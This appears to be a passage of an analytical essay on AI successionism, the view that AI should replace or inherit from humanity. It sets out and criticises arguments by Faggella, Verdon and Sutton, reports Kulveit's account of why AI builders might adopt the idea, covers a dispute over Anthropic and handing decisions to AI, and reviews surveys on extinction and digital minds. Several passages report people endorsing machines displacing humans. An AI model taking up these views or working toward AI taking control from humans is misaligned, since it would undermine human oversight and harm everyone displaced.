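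Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to stop anyone from questioning their own side. A segregationist could have put the same question to a white neighbour who objected to segregation. His reply is a good answer to people who use loyalty to excuse cruelty, but it is less convincing when one's own group faces removal. People under attack do not have to prove they are better than their attackers before resisting. Williams's essay therefore gives people good grounds for refusing to be replaced, though not for mistreating machines that can suffer.

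### The torch and the flame

Faggella wants people to build what he calls a worthy successor. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces his definition: a mind of such power and wisdom that people would be glad to let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He explained why at a symposium in New York in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who was there, summarises his talk in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026):

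1. The capacity for experience and moral value, which he calls a flame, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.
2. Humanity is currently the torch that carries this flame, but may not be the best one.
3. AI might carry it much further, with forms of bliss and moral value that people could never imagine.
4. If so, people should let it.

Faggella's moral argument appeals to impartiality. Most people agree that a stranger's pain is as bad as their own, even if they do less about it. Faggella extends this to joy and to beings of any kind. A doubter may find it hard to object because his definition of a "worthy successor" includes everything she might ask for, and excludes any machine she would not gladly prefer to humanity. She can accept the whole argument and still believe that no machine could ever qualify.

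In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander shows how demanding the definition might be by considering what would make him more willing to accept AIs as successors. He asks whether they would be conscious, and notes that existing AIs have nothing like the brain waves that seem closely linked to consciousness in people. He would also want them to be separate individuals, not one hive mind. Finally, he asks whether they would care about art and philosophy, since a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to study physics but might have none to make music.

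Nobody knows how to test whether a machine can feel, the most important of these conditions. If people handed the world to machines that felt nothing, conscious experience would end, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Anyone who accepts Faggella's first premise therefore has a strong reason to wait.

Samuel's deeper objection is that value is always value to someone. When someone calls machines more valuable than people, she asks, "more valuable to whom?" A warm house is good for the family inside, but if nobody could ever live in it or care about it, its warmth would be good for no one. On her view, it makes no sense to rank humanity below its successors from no one's point of view, and human lives already have value to the people living them. Williams had made much the same point about importance.

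Faggella could reply that conscious machines would be someone too, and that their lives would have value to them. This is a fair answer, but those machines don't exist yet. If people never build them, nobody misses out, whereas people who die to make room for them lose everything. He could then point out that most people care what happens to future humans, who don't exist yet either. So Samuel's objection is strong against killing living people for the sake of better minds, but weaker against a slow change in which nobody dies early and each generation has fewer human children and more machine ones.

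Comparing people to torches also implies that they are worth only as much as what they carry, and people do not usually value each other like that. A widow gets no comfort from hearing that two men as happy as her husband was have been born elsewhere. In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved from extinction. They think it might be useful to plan a successor that could hand down this value, but only in case something like climate change or an incurable virus brings humanity close to extinction.

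The image of a flame can also support the case against giving way to machines. In Isaacson's account of the quarrel with Page, Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, and he meant that people should not let anything put it out.

### The will of the universe

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes online as Beff Jezos, relies on the idea of progress. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the reasoning behind it:

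1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which is roughly disorder.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all results of this process, so the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations.
3. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
4. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and intelligence will have to move out of biological bodies to spread to the stars.
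5. People should therefore help it to do so.

The text adds that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". It predicts that people will one day see attachment to the human form the way they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. It also points out that humans would never have existed if every earlier species could have stopped new ones from branching off.

A reader can find this attractive even if she thinks uploading is a fantasy. She may simply favour progress, dislike fearful regulation and enjoy thinking that her work on a website belongs to a story fourteen billion years long. Sutton tells a similar story, in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life and life is now giving rise to designed minds. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) moves directly from a forecast to a recommendation. He writes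 that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that what *is* the case does not by itself imply anything about what *ought* to be. A comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the same point with a story. Your mother has treatable cancer, but her doctor says it is the will of the universe for her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining how nitrogen moves through soil, which may all be correct but gives no reason to let her die.

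According to a post in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, supporters who hear this objection tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if the outcome is certain, it doesn't need anyone's help, and if people can speed it up, they can presumably slow it down. The first of Sutton's four steps also describes a political situation, which can change. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though they had no world authority over them then either.

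A better answer would be that every moral view has to start from some assumption, and that it is reasonable to value the growth of life and intelligence. Most people are glad that evolution did not stop at bacteria. But survivors are bound to be glad, and that does not show that the species they displaced should have helped them.

The physics does not support the recommendation either. Thermodynamics describes which way a process will run but not how fast it should run. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy far more quickly than a living forest does, but that is no reason to start one. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because evolution would put it at a disadvantage. It offers no evidence for this claim, and if the claim is wrong, the universe could fill with successful machines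 that experience nothing.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the suggestion that loyalty to humans is out of date. In an interview in *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she complains that people present antihumanism as a "more enlightened frame of mind" and treat humanists as stuck in the past. She considers antihumanism a symptom of a lonely and exhausted society that has lost faith in other people. She may be right about the cause, but antihumanism could still be correct.

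Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* is more useful here. She argues that the word erases what is most important about being human. People call a machine superhuman when it does certain tasks better than they do, mostly tasks that someone would pay for. A machine could beat every human at those tasks without having loved anyone or been afraid. So people can grant that machines are more capable without granting that they are better beings, though successionist arguments often depend on moving from the first claim to the second.

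Vallor does not want to keep people exactly as they are. She calls the older belief in a fixed human nature "the naive version of humanism". A humanist like her could welcome an implant that restores a blind person's sight, and perhaps one that adds a new sense, while refusing to be replaced by machines.

### People who have not agreed

None of the four arguments requires people to agree to be replaced. A successor built by one company would affect eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of Faggella or Verdon.

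Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. But he also expects succession to happen because nobody can coordinate to stop it, and a change that people can't prevent is hardly voluntary. He noted that most people already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons. People usually raise this as a complaint, and it doesn't entitle anyone to take another decision away from them.

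He also thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants. The charge applies at least as much to people who build a successor, since later generations could reverse a decision to wait but might not be able to reverse a handover. Successionists argue more convincingly that no generation asks its ancestors' permission. Medieval farmers did not agree to the modern world, and many would have hated it, but their descendants at least existed to live in it.

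A milder kind of successionism would avoid much of the problem. A contributor to *Alignment and succession*, on the forum LessWrong, agrees that nobody should fill the universe with whatever maximises some formula for intelligence or entropy. But he can imagine a time when people know a particular AI well, find it compassionate and wise, and prefer it as a successor. If everybody chose this freely, nobody would be replaced against their will. If some people still wanted human grandchildren, they would need somewhere to raise them.

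### Applause in New York

Samuel's article also gives evidence of how people receive these arguments. The invitation-only symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences, and Samuel could attend on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the American government's AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

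Faggella's talk received loud applause. Afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should take charge of its own evolution and humanity's, though only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and so, in a sense, the human spirit would live on. His reasoning is closer to Moravec's idea of inheritance, and to symbolic survival in terror management theory, than to Faggella's flame, since he did not mention whether the AIs would feel anything.

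Not all the guests called themselves successionists, and some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. Faggella chose the guests, so their applause is weak evidence of how other audiences would receive the arguments. Samuel opposes successionism and wrote the article to call for a new humanism, and she may have picked out the most startling remarks. She says successionism is not a fringe view, but she thinks the average person would find it repugnant. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people believe AI should replace humanity but that those who do hold very influential positions.

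Samuel does not report how likely the guests thought any of this was. Faggella had asked them what people should do *if* AI could carry the flame further, so even a guest who thought conscious machines were impossible could have applauded.

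## Why the idea spreads among people who build AI

Faggella's audience in New York included people from leading AI companies. Unlike most people who wonder about being replaced by machines, these people help build them. Some people in the industry think their technology might kill everyone. Anyone in that position might be glad to hear that replacement would be a good thing.

### Cognitive dissonance and its troubles

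Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of having beliefs or actions that conflict with each other. The American psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, he held that people feel this discomfort when they notice a conflict, and that they try to relieve it and avoid information that would make it worse. Someone who disapproves of the meat industry might feel it while eating pork chops. He could relieve it by no longer eating them, or by deciding that the meat industry isn't so bad.

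In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to say that a boring task was interesting. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* explains that $1, unlike $20, is not a good reason to lie. Those paid $1 were more likely to say afterwards that the task really had been interesting, as if they had changed their opinion to match what they had said.

Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse because, in theory, people who feel forced have an excuse and so have less dissonance to resolve. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees, which students generally oppose. Researchers told some students that writing the essay was voluntary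 and simply told others to write it, while a third group wrote about something neutral.

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | Support for the policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to argue against their own view | 6.50 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Told to argue against their own view | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Wrote a neutral essay | 6.91 | 1.89 | 2.14 |

Under cognitive dissonance theory, students who felt freer should have changed their minds more, but they didn't. Both groups who argued against their own view still ended up more favourable to the policy than the neutral group. Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this tends to support the theory's core idea. It could also mean that people are persuaded by the arguments they think up, whether or not they feel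 any discomfort.

Critics pointed out that the students who received instructions still felt moderately free, so they may have felt some discomfort too. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) replies that nine earlier studies had even freer "low-choice" groups and were still counted as support for the theory. The paper does not claim to have disproved the theory, but it warns that the theory allows for many ways of reducing discomfort, such as deciding that the matter is trivial, which could make it impossible to refute.

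Festinger's best-known case has held up less well. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which he wrote with two colleagues, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. It reports that when neither came, the believers kept their faith and began seeking converts. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the group had sought converts before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and her followers dispersed.

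*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* adds evidence from outside the laboratory. Military conscripts do not come to justify their service as cognitive dissonance theory predicts, and hazing does not make student fraternities more united. Unlike conscripts, engineers at AI companies can resign, so this evidence bears on them only indirectly. The theory still has defenders. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a sceptical article in The New Yorker, argues that the magazine ignored additional evidence.

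It is still plausible that people's opinions shift to fit what they do. The shift in the replication was small, but writing one essay is a much smaller commitment than spending years on a career.

### Kulveit's five tensions

In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit used cognitive dissonance to explain why successionism might spread. His essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) treats ideas as memes, units of culture that people copy from each other and alter as they go. An idea can do well in this process without being true, for example because it makes people feel better. Kulveit finds five tensions that an idea about AI could relieve:

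- **Guilt:** Most people who make AI more capable know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they want to be the heroes of their own lives.
- **Grief:** People value their abilities and achievements, and better machines may make these matter less.
- **Dread:** The thought of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is painful to dwell on.
- **Fear of losing:** People want to be on the winning side, which is hard if they resist something that looks inevitable.
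- **Faith in progress:** Technology has generally made life better for centuries, so warnings about AI clash with a belief that has served people well.

He expects these tensions to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as more powerful AI draws near. In a story that relieved these tensions, AI developers would have to be heroes on the right side of history, and the future would have to turn out well.

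People build such stories by combining ideas they have already heard, and most of the combinations don't spread. Kulveit thinks a successful one could draw on contempt for humanity, which makes losing humanity seem less bad. Builders can see themselves as parents if they accept that machines are our children, or as civil-rights campaigners if they accept that preferring humans is a prejudice. Claims about the direction of history make human defeat seem inevitable. Kulveit also sees similarities to the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed and power.

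Many of these ideas are much older than the AI industry, so Kulveit has to explain why people inside it take them up now. He suggests that one new factor is AI itself, since chatbots that seem conscious may win people's sympathy and spread ideas about partnership between humans and machines. But companies also have reasons to train their chatbots to seem harmless and deny being conscious, so he is unsure of the overall effect.

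### An engineer who keeps building

Suppose Helen trains models at an AI company and thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will destroy humanity. She also thinks she is a good person, and her job makes it hard for her to believe both.

Helen could resign, but she would lose her salary and perhaps many of her friends. She could decide that the danger is much smaller. She could tell herself that it is better for careful people to build AI than careless ones, or that she has to stay close to the work to make it safer. Kulveit mentions all of these excuses for staying and considers successionism a less common response. Some of the excuses may be correct. But if she lowers her estimate of the danger, the next alarming experiment may raise it again, and if she stays to keep out somebody worse, she still has reason to dread the outcome.

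Then a colleague tells her that the machines will be humanity's children, and that they were always going to inherit the world. If she accepts this, she can keep her job and still think that machines have a one in ten chance of replacing everyone, because she no longer has to call that a disaster. She may even be proud of her part in it.

Kulveit points out a confusion that could make this step easier. Helen might reasonably agree that some kind of succession could be desirable one day, but it doesn't follow that the kind she is helping to bring about, if nobody prevents it, would be good.

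Helen takes the forecast seriously, which is why she feels guilty, but she doubts that replacement would be good. On bad days she could still take comfort in the thought that it would be. A colleague who considers a machine takeover impossible has much less need of comfort, except about his own skills losing their value. Kulveit's account therefore does little to explain why replacement attracts people who reject the forecast altogether.

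People can also admit the fear and keep building AI. In the published version of his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark calls it "inherently very scary" that AI systems contain something complex that people can't fully explain or predict. He co-founded Anthropic, an AI company, and was helping to run it when he wrote this. Evidently, people can fear their own work without coming to approve of being replaced by it.

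### An explanation that fits both sides

Kulveit offers no data, and no study appears to have tested his account. Researchers could ask applicants to AI companies what they think of machine successors, ask them again two years later, and compare those who got jobs with those who didn't. If Kulveit is right, support for successionism should have grown more among those who got jobs, especially those who were worried at the start. If the people hired already favoured it when they applied, the industry may attract people with that view.

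Readers of the essay raised another form of this second possibility. One thought most successionists never feel the fear or sadness, because they assume progress is good. Another defended a version of the view and mentioned that he did not work in AI, so he had no guilt of that kind to relieve. He reasoned that humans will probably find some way to destroy themselves anyway, and that powerful AI would at least leave something intelligent behind.

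The most probing criticism came in a comment that others in the discussion attribute to Richard Ngo, who has done research at OpenAI. He agreed that the spread of ideas deserves study, but thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. He also said that one could write much the same essay about "AI safety". He thought Kulveit had given one side a new weapon, and should have explained how ideas spread and argued against successionism separately before combining the two.

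One commenter recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. Another wondered whether his own pessimism was comfortable. He reasoned that if doom is nearly certain, more bad news hardly hurts, and he won't be to blame if he fails to prevent it.

Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom and had made notes for an essay on it, though they were far from a draft. He had found that readers missed the point of the general theory without an example. He said any example would have been controversial, because explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, but he accepted that he could have used several.

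If relief from discomfort can explain both welcoming machine successors and fearing them, it can't explain why a particular engineer does one rather than the other. That must depend on something else, such as her friends, her temperament or the arguments she finds convincing.

The theory also offers an easy way to avoid those arguments. When Helen says it would be wrong to enslave a conscious machine, a colleague can answer that she only thinks so because she feels guilty, without discussing the machine. Kulveit openly says that he is setting aside whether successionism is true, and that he thinks it is false and dangerous. He briefly gives some counterarguments, including that most people want their children to inherit the future.

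Another critic objected that many people reach their views by reasoning about value and consciousness. Kulveit answered that these subjects are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. Dietrich, a philosopher, does want machine successors, though few others in his field may agree with him. The same difficulty would also let people who want humans to stay in charge find impressive reasons for what they already wanted to believe.

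### Where caution is unfashionable

An engineer may also talk about replacement because her colleagues admire it. The writer Jasmine Sun has spent much of her time among AI researchers in San Francisco, going to their parties and interviewing them off the record. She described their world in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Sun says people who want AI to move quickly have made "doomer" almost a slur. They picture a doomer as a timid pessimist who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and would still be a peasant. They admire people who build something disruptive and describe it as shockingly as possible. The start-up Mechanize promises to automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, has used the slogan "Cheat on everything". Sun calls this vice signalling, the opposite of showing off one's virtue.

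She thinks the main effect is on what talented young people decide to do. Few people can build the most advanced AI, so it matters if some of them avoid safety work because it looks unambitious. Technical safety research has suffered less than other cautious work, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the dangers of AI. She says "doomer" has been a very effective insult in Washington policy debates.

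In private, the researchers she met sounded less bold. When she asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them had no idea, and many called it a scary time. Their reasons for building AI anyway included hope for humanity, a belief that somebody will build it regardless, and a wish to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass" once machines do most of the work. This last motive could explain why someone like Helen stays in her job, with no need for a story about machine successors.

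Sun also met a few people whose views she calls "successionist-lite". One told her at a conference that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about a future in which "the monkeys", meaning people, "are still running the show". Another was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun thinks some of these people believe that more intelligent beings deserve more, while others just find machines a more interesting thought experiment. That curiosity is closer to Ruth's enjoyment of *Colossus* than to approval, but it's more worrying in someone with influence over AI.

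She doesn't think these views are common in AI companies, and her examples come from people she can't name. Mechanize's promise is not successionism, because wanting machines to do all the work is different from wanting them to replace humanity.

### Price's "Cheerful Apocalyptics"

The writer David Price reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay for The Wall Street Journal, which Slashdot quotes at length. He used the term "Cheerful Apocalyptics" for people in AI who are untroubled that machines might displace humanity. He described their view as niche but held by some influential people, and suspected that a distaste for the human body lay behind it.

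Price asked Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought wiping them out would be OK. He did not say that people are holding the universe back or that he wants them to die.

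Price also spoke to Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer, who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it. Lanier had heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He told Price that AI researchers often made such remarks at dinners and parties. He also estimated that few people actually believe humanity should get out of the way.

Lanier was giving an impression, not a count. If he is right on both points, people discuss the idea far more often than they believe it. Admiration for outrageous talk would explain this, but a few sincere believers who attend many dinners could give the same impression.

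### Does talk of overwhelming machines sell them?

A more cynical explanation is that such talk is good for business, because a machine that might take over the world sounds more valuable than one that edits spreadsheets. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building it. In his essay for Noema, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argues that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the future to a small group of technologists.

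Critics may help to sell AI without meaning to. In 2021 the American historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as warnings. For example, a company claims that its product can control people's behaviour, and a critic writes a frightening book about how it does so. The book brings the critic attention and gives the company free confirmation that its product works. Vinsel's complaint was mainly about the critics, so it doesn't imply that companies spread frightening stories on purpose.

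There is good evidence that warnings about AI are not only marketing. Sun's researchers expressed their fears off the record, when they had nothing to sell. She says editors nearly always ask her whether claims about AI's abilities are "just marketing", and she answers by checking whether academics, officials and independent experts agree. Many of them do on some risks, such as cyberattacks. AI's power has also become harder to dismiss as marketing since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

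Talk of replacement in particular seems to put customers off. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to machines because they fear it feeds a public backlash. That same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, invoked the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave humanity, not robots, dominion over the Earth. Sun finds that the public responds best to advances in health and science, so a company that wanted to be popular would do better to talk about cures.

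The commercial explanation may still apply to investors and recruits, who might be excited by a promise that frightens voters. But it explains claims that AI will be immensely powerful better than it explains the belief that people should make way for AI.

### The dispute between Axios and Amodei

A public argument in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish who holds such views. On 25 November the news site Axios published Mills's report that many people inside Anthropic shared the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions had told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. She also cited an old product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

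Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he had described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to principles derived from human values. But Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

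Amodei rejected the report the same day. He wrote that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*).

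Those remarks are mostly compatible with his denial, since someone can want an AI to make a medical decision without wanting it to rule. The economy run by AI is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he had offered it as a possibility, not a recommendation. Mills's report began with "some decision-making power", and the claim that this could lead to giving up free will came from critics. Amodei does not say in any of the remarks she quoted that machines should replace humanity.

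Amodei's rivals had been presenting themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans for commercial and political advantage without making their products any different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei had a commercial interest too, as Anthropic had gone public the week before.

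Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that only some who expect it think it would be good. Her evidence about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed people and does not show how many of the staff expect a handover or how many would welcome one.

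## What surveys show about who would welcome such a future

Lanier and Ball were describing people they had met. In a survey, researchers can ask hundreds of strangers the same question, but many surveys cover slightly different topics from replacement, such as human extinction or a ban on advanced AI. Extinction is the best place to start, because humans would die out if machines replaced them without uploading anyone.

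### People who call extinction good

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. About two-thirds of each sample said it would be bad. Those who said it would be good made up 6.5% of 185 Americans in July 2022, 9.1% of 143 people in China in February 2023 and 6.8% of 251 Americans in March 2024. The rest of each sample, between 21% and 27%, said it would be neither.

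In the first American sample, 6.5% means about 12 of 185 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 4% and 11%, and this sample was not random, because participants had signed up to Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Chinese figure comes from 13 people, after the researchers removed 59 of the 202 respondents for failing an attention check. A few careless people could still have passed the check and ticked "good" without thinking.

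Most participants also assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, though they were about equally divided on whether it would be sudden or gradual. Moravec, by contrast, promised humanity a long and comfortable retirement. Someone might reject the catastrophe but accept the retirement. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander expects that even Larry Page would side with humans against an invading alien fleet, and says he himself would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if the AI did not want to replace humans by force. If he pictured a massacre when answering a survey, his answer would count as opposition.

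Making human extinction painless would probably not win most people over. Participants thought a painless extinction would be less bad than a painful one, but on average they still considered it bad. Their strongest reasons were that extinction would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations and hurt the people who died. Machines that preserved human knowledge would partly answer the first objection, and a painless succession would answer the third. The duty to future generations is harder to satisfy, unless people agree with Moravec and Sutton that machines can be those generations.

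The people who answered "neither" matter more to a successionist than the few who answered "good", because there are more of them and they might be open to persuasion. But some of them may not have had a settled view. Right after the first question, Coleman and colleagues asked the same 251 Americans how bad extinction would be, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). Only 66% had called it bad on the first question, but 74% chose 5 or higher on the second, so at least 19 of the 85 people who had answered "good" or "neither" then rated it as fairly bad. The wording of the second question may have influenced them, because it asked only about badness.

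People can also want humanity to survive without putting survival first. In the 2022 American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority", but the 2024 sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, below law and order and above better transport. This low rank doesn't mean that people would welcome extinction. The typical American in both samples put the chance of it at only 5%, and hospitals and schools are more urgent for most families.

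### What people think would be lost

In an older series of experiments, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied why people think human extinction is bad. They first asked 183 Americans whether it would be bad, and 78% said yes. People who expected humanity's future to be better also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. This fits the idea that disappointment with people makes their replacement easier to accept, because someone who expects little from humanity has less to lose. But a gloomy mood could also affect both answers.

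The researchers then adapted a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Going from 80% to 100% adds far fewer deaths, but humanity can never recover from it. Anyone who thinks the second difference is greater considers extinction uniquely bad.

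Each participant saw one of five versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
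| People die, with a reminder that humanity could otherwise have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if humanity survives it will reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the plain version, most participants seem to have been thinking about the victims. When they read that surviving humans would eventually live without war, crime or sadness, most judged that future to be the greater loss. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so thinking harder does not obviously lead people to accept humanity's end.

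These results suggest that a person's view of replacement may depend on which future she has read about. Faggella compares the bliss that machines might experience with humanity as it is now. Someone who had just read about a human utopia might be less impressed by the machines' bliss. A fair test would describe both futures equally favorably.

Participants who read the utopia version were also told that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Machine successors might prevent that loss, so researchers could add a version in which everyone dies but machines carry on human science and art. A large drop in the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad would suggest that they had been mourning the culture, while little change would suggest that they had been mourning the people.

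The infertility version comes closest to a slow succession, in which nobody dies early but people have fewer and fewer children. British participants were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad in this version than in the plain one. Among Americans, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. But participants were comparing the end of humanity with a disaster it could recover from, so they may still have thought universal infertility much less terrible than universal death.

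Schubert and colleagues also tested students at the University of Oxford. In the plain version, 34% of the 99 students did not give the expected ranking, compared with 17% of the British sample and 12% of the American one. Some may have thought it kinder to kill everyone than to leave a fifth of humanity in the ruins, and others may have misread the question.

### Surveys about AI

The extinction surveys support Samuel's view in Vox that most people would reject replacement, but their questions didn't describe any machine successors. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's 2019 British survey came closer to this by asking about machines replacing the need for humans. Eight percent of respondents were excited by the idea, though some of them may only have been looking forward to working less. A similar share of people call extinction good, but there is no evidence that the same sort of people gave both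 answers.

Survey questions about being replaced by AI are often about work, and people can expect to lose their jobs to AI without having any opinion about the end of humanity. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2018 survey in which 29% of British respondents said they would avoid AI for fear of losing their jobs. It also cites a global survey, published in 2022, in which 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reports that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them within the next few years.

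The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, surveyed adults in the United States in 2021 and 2023. Anthis and Pauketat (2024) report that opposition to building digital minds grew between the two surveys. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. People who want to ban smarter-than-human AI can hardly want it to replace humans soon, so if people answered consistently, at most 37% could favour such a replacement. The real share is presumably far lower, since people may oppose a ban for other reasons, such as wanting better medicines or disliking regulation.

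The same survey found that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. That isn't a sign of successionism either, because a person may think it wrong to mistreat a machine that can suffer and still hope nobody ever builds one.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI with subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing and feeling pleasure or pain. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed. In a survey a year earlier, 69% wanted to ban sentient AI. Part of the reason for the difference may be that "subjective experience" sounds less alarming than "sentient", and that Dreksler's respondents could take a neutral position or say they didn't know.

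The researchers were more willing than the public to see AI with subjective experience built. Only 17% of them agreed that developers should never choose to build it, compared with 41% of the public. They were also less worried, though 46% of them agreed that such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience, compared with 59% of the public.

But only about 35% of the researchers thought that AI with subjective experience should have rights to things like energy, maintenance and self-development, compared with 49% of the public. A successionist would presumably want machines to have all of these. So AI researchers in general don't seem especially sympathetic to machines, even if they are keener than the public to build them.

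The two groups also disagreed about whether a very capable machine would need subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. When they hear about machine successors, members of the public may therefore assume that anything able to run a civilisation could also enjoy it, while researchers may be more likely to consider the possibility that such a civilisation would contain no one able to enjoy anything.

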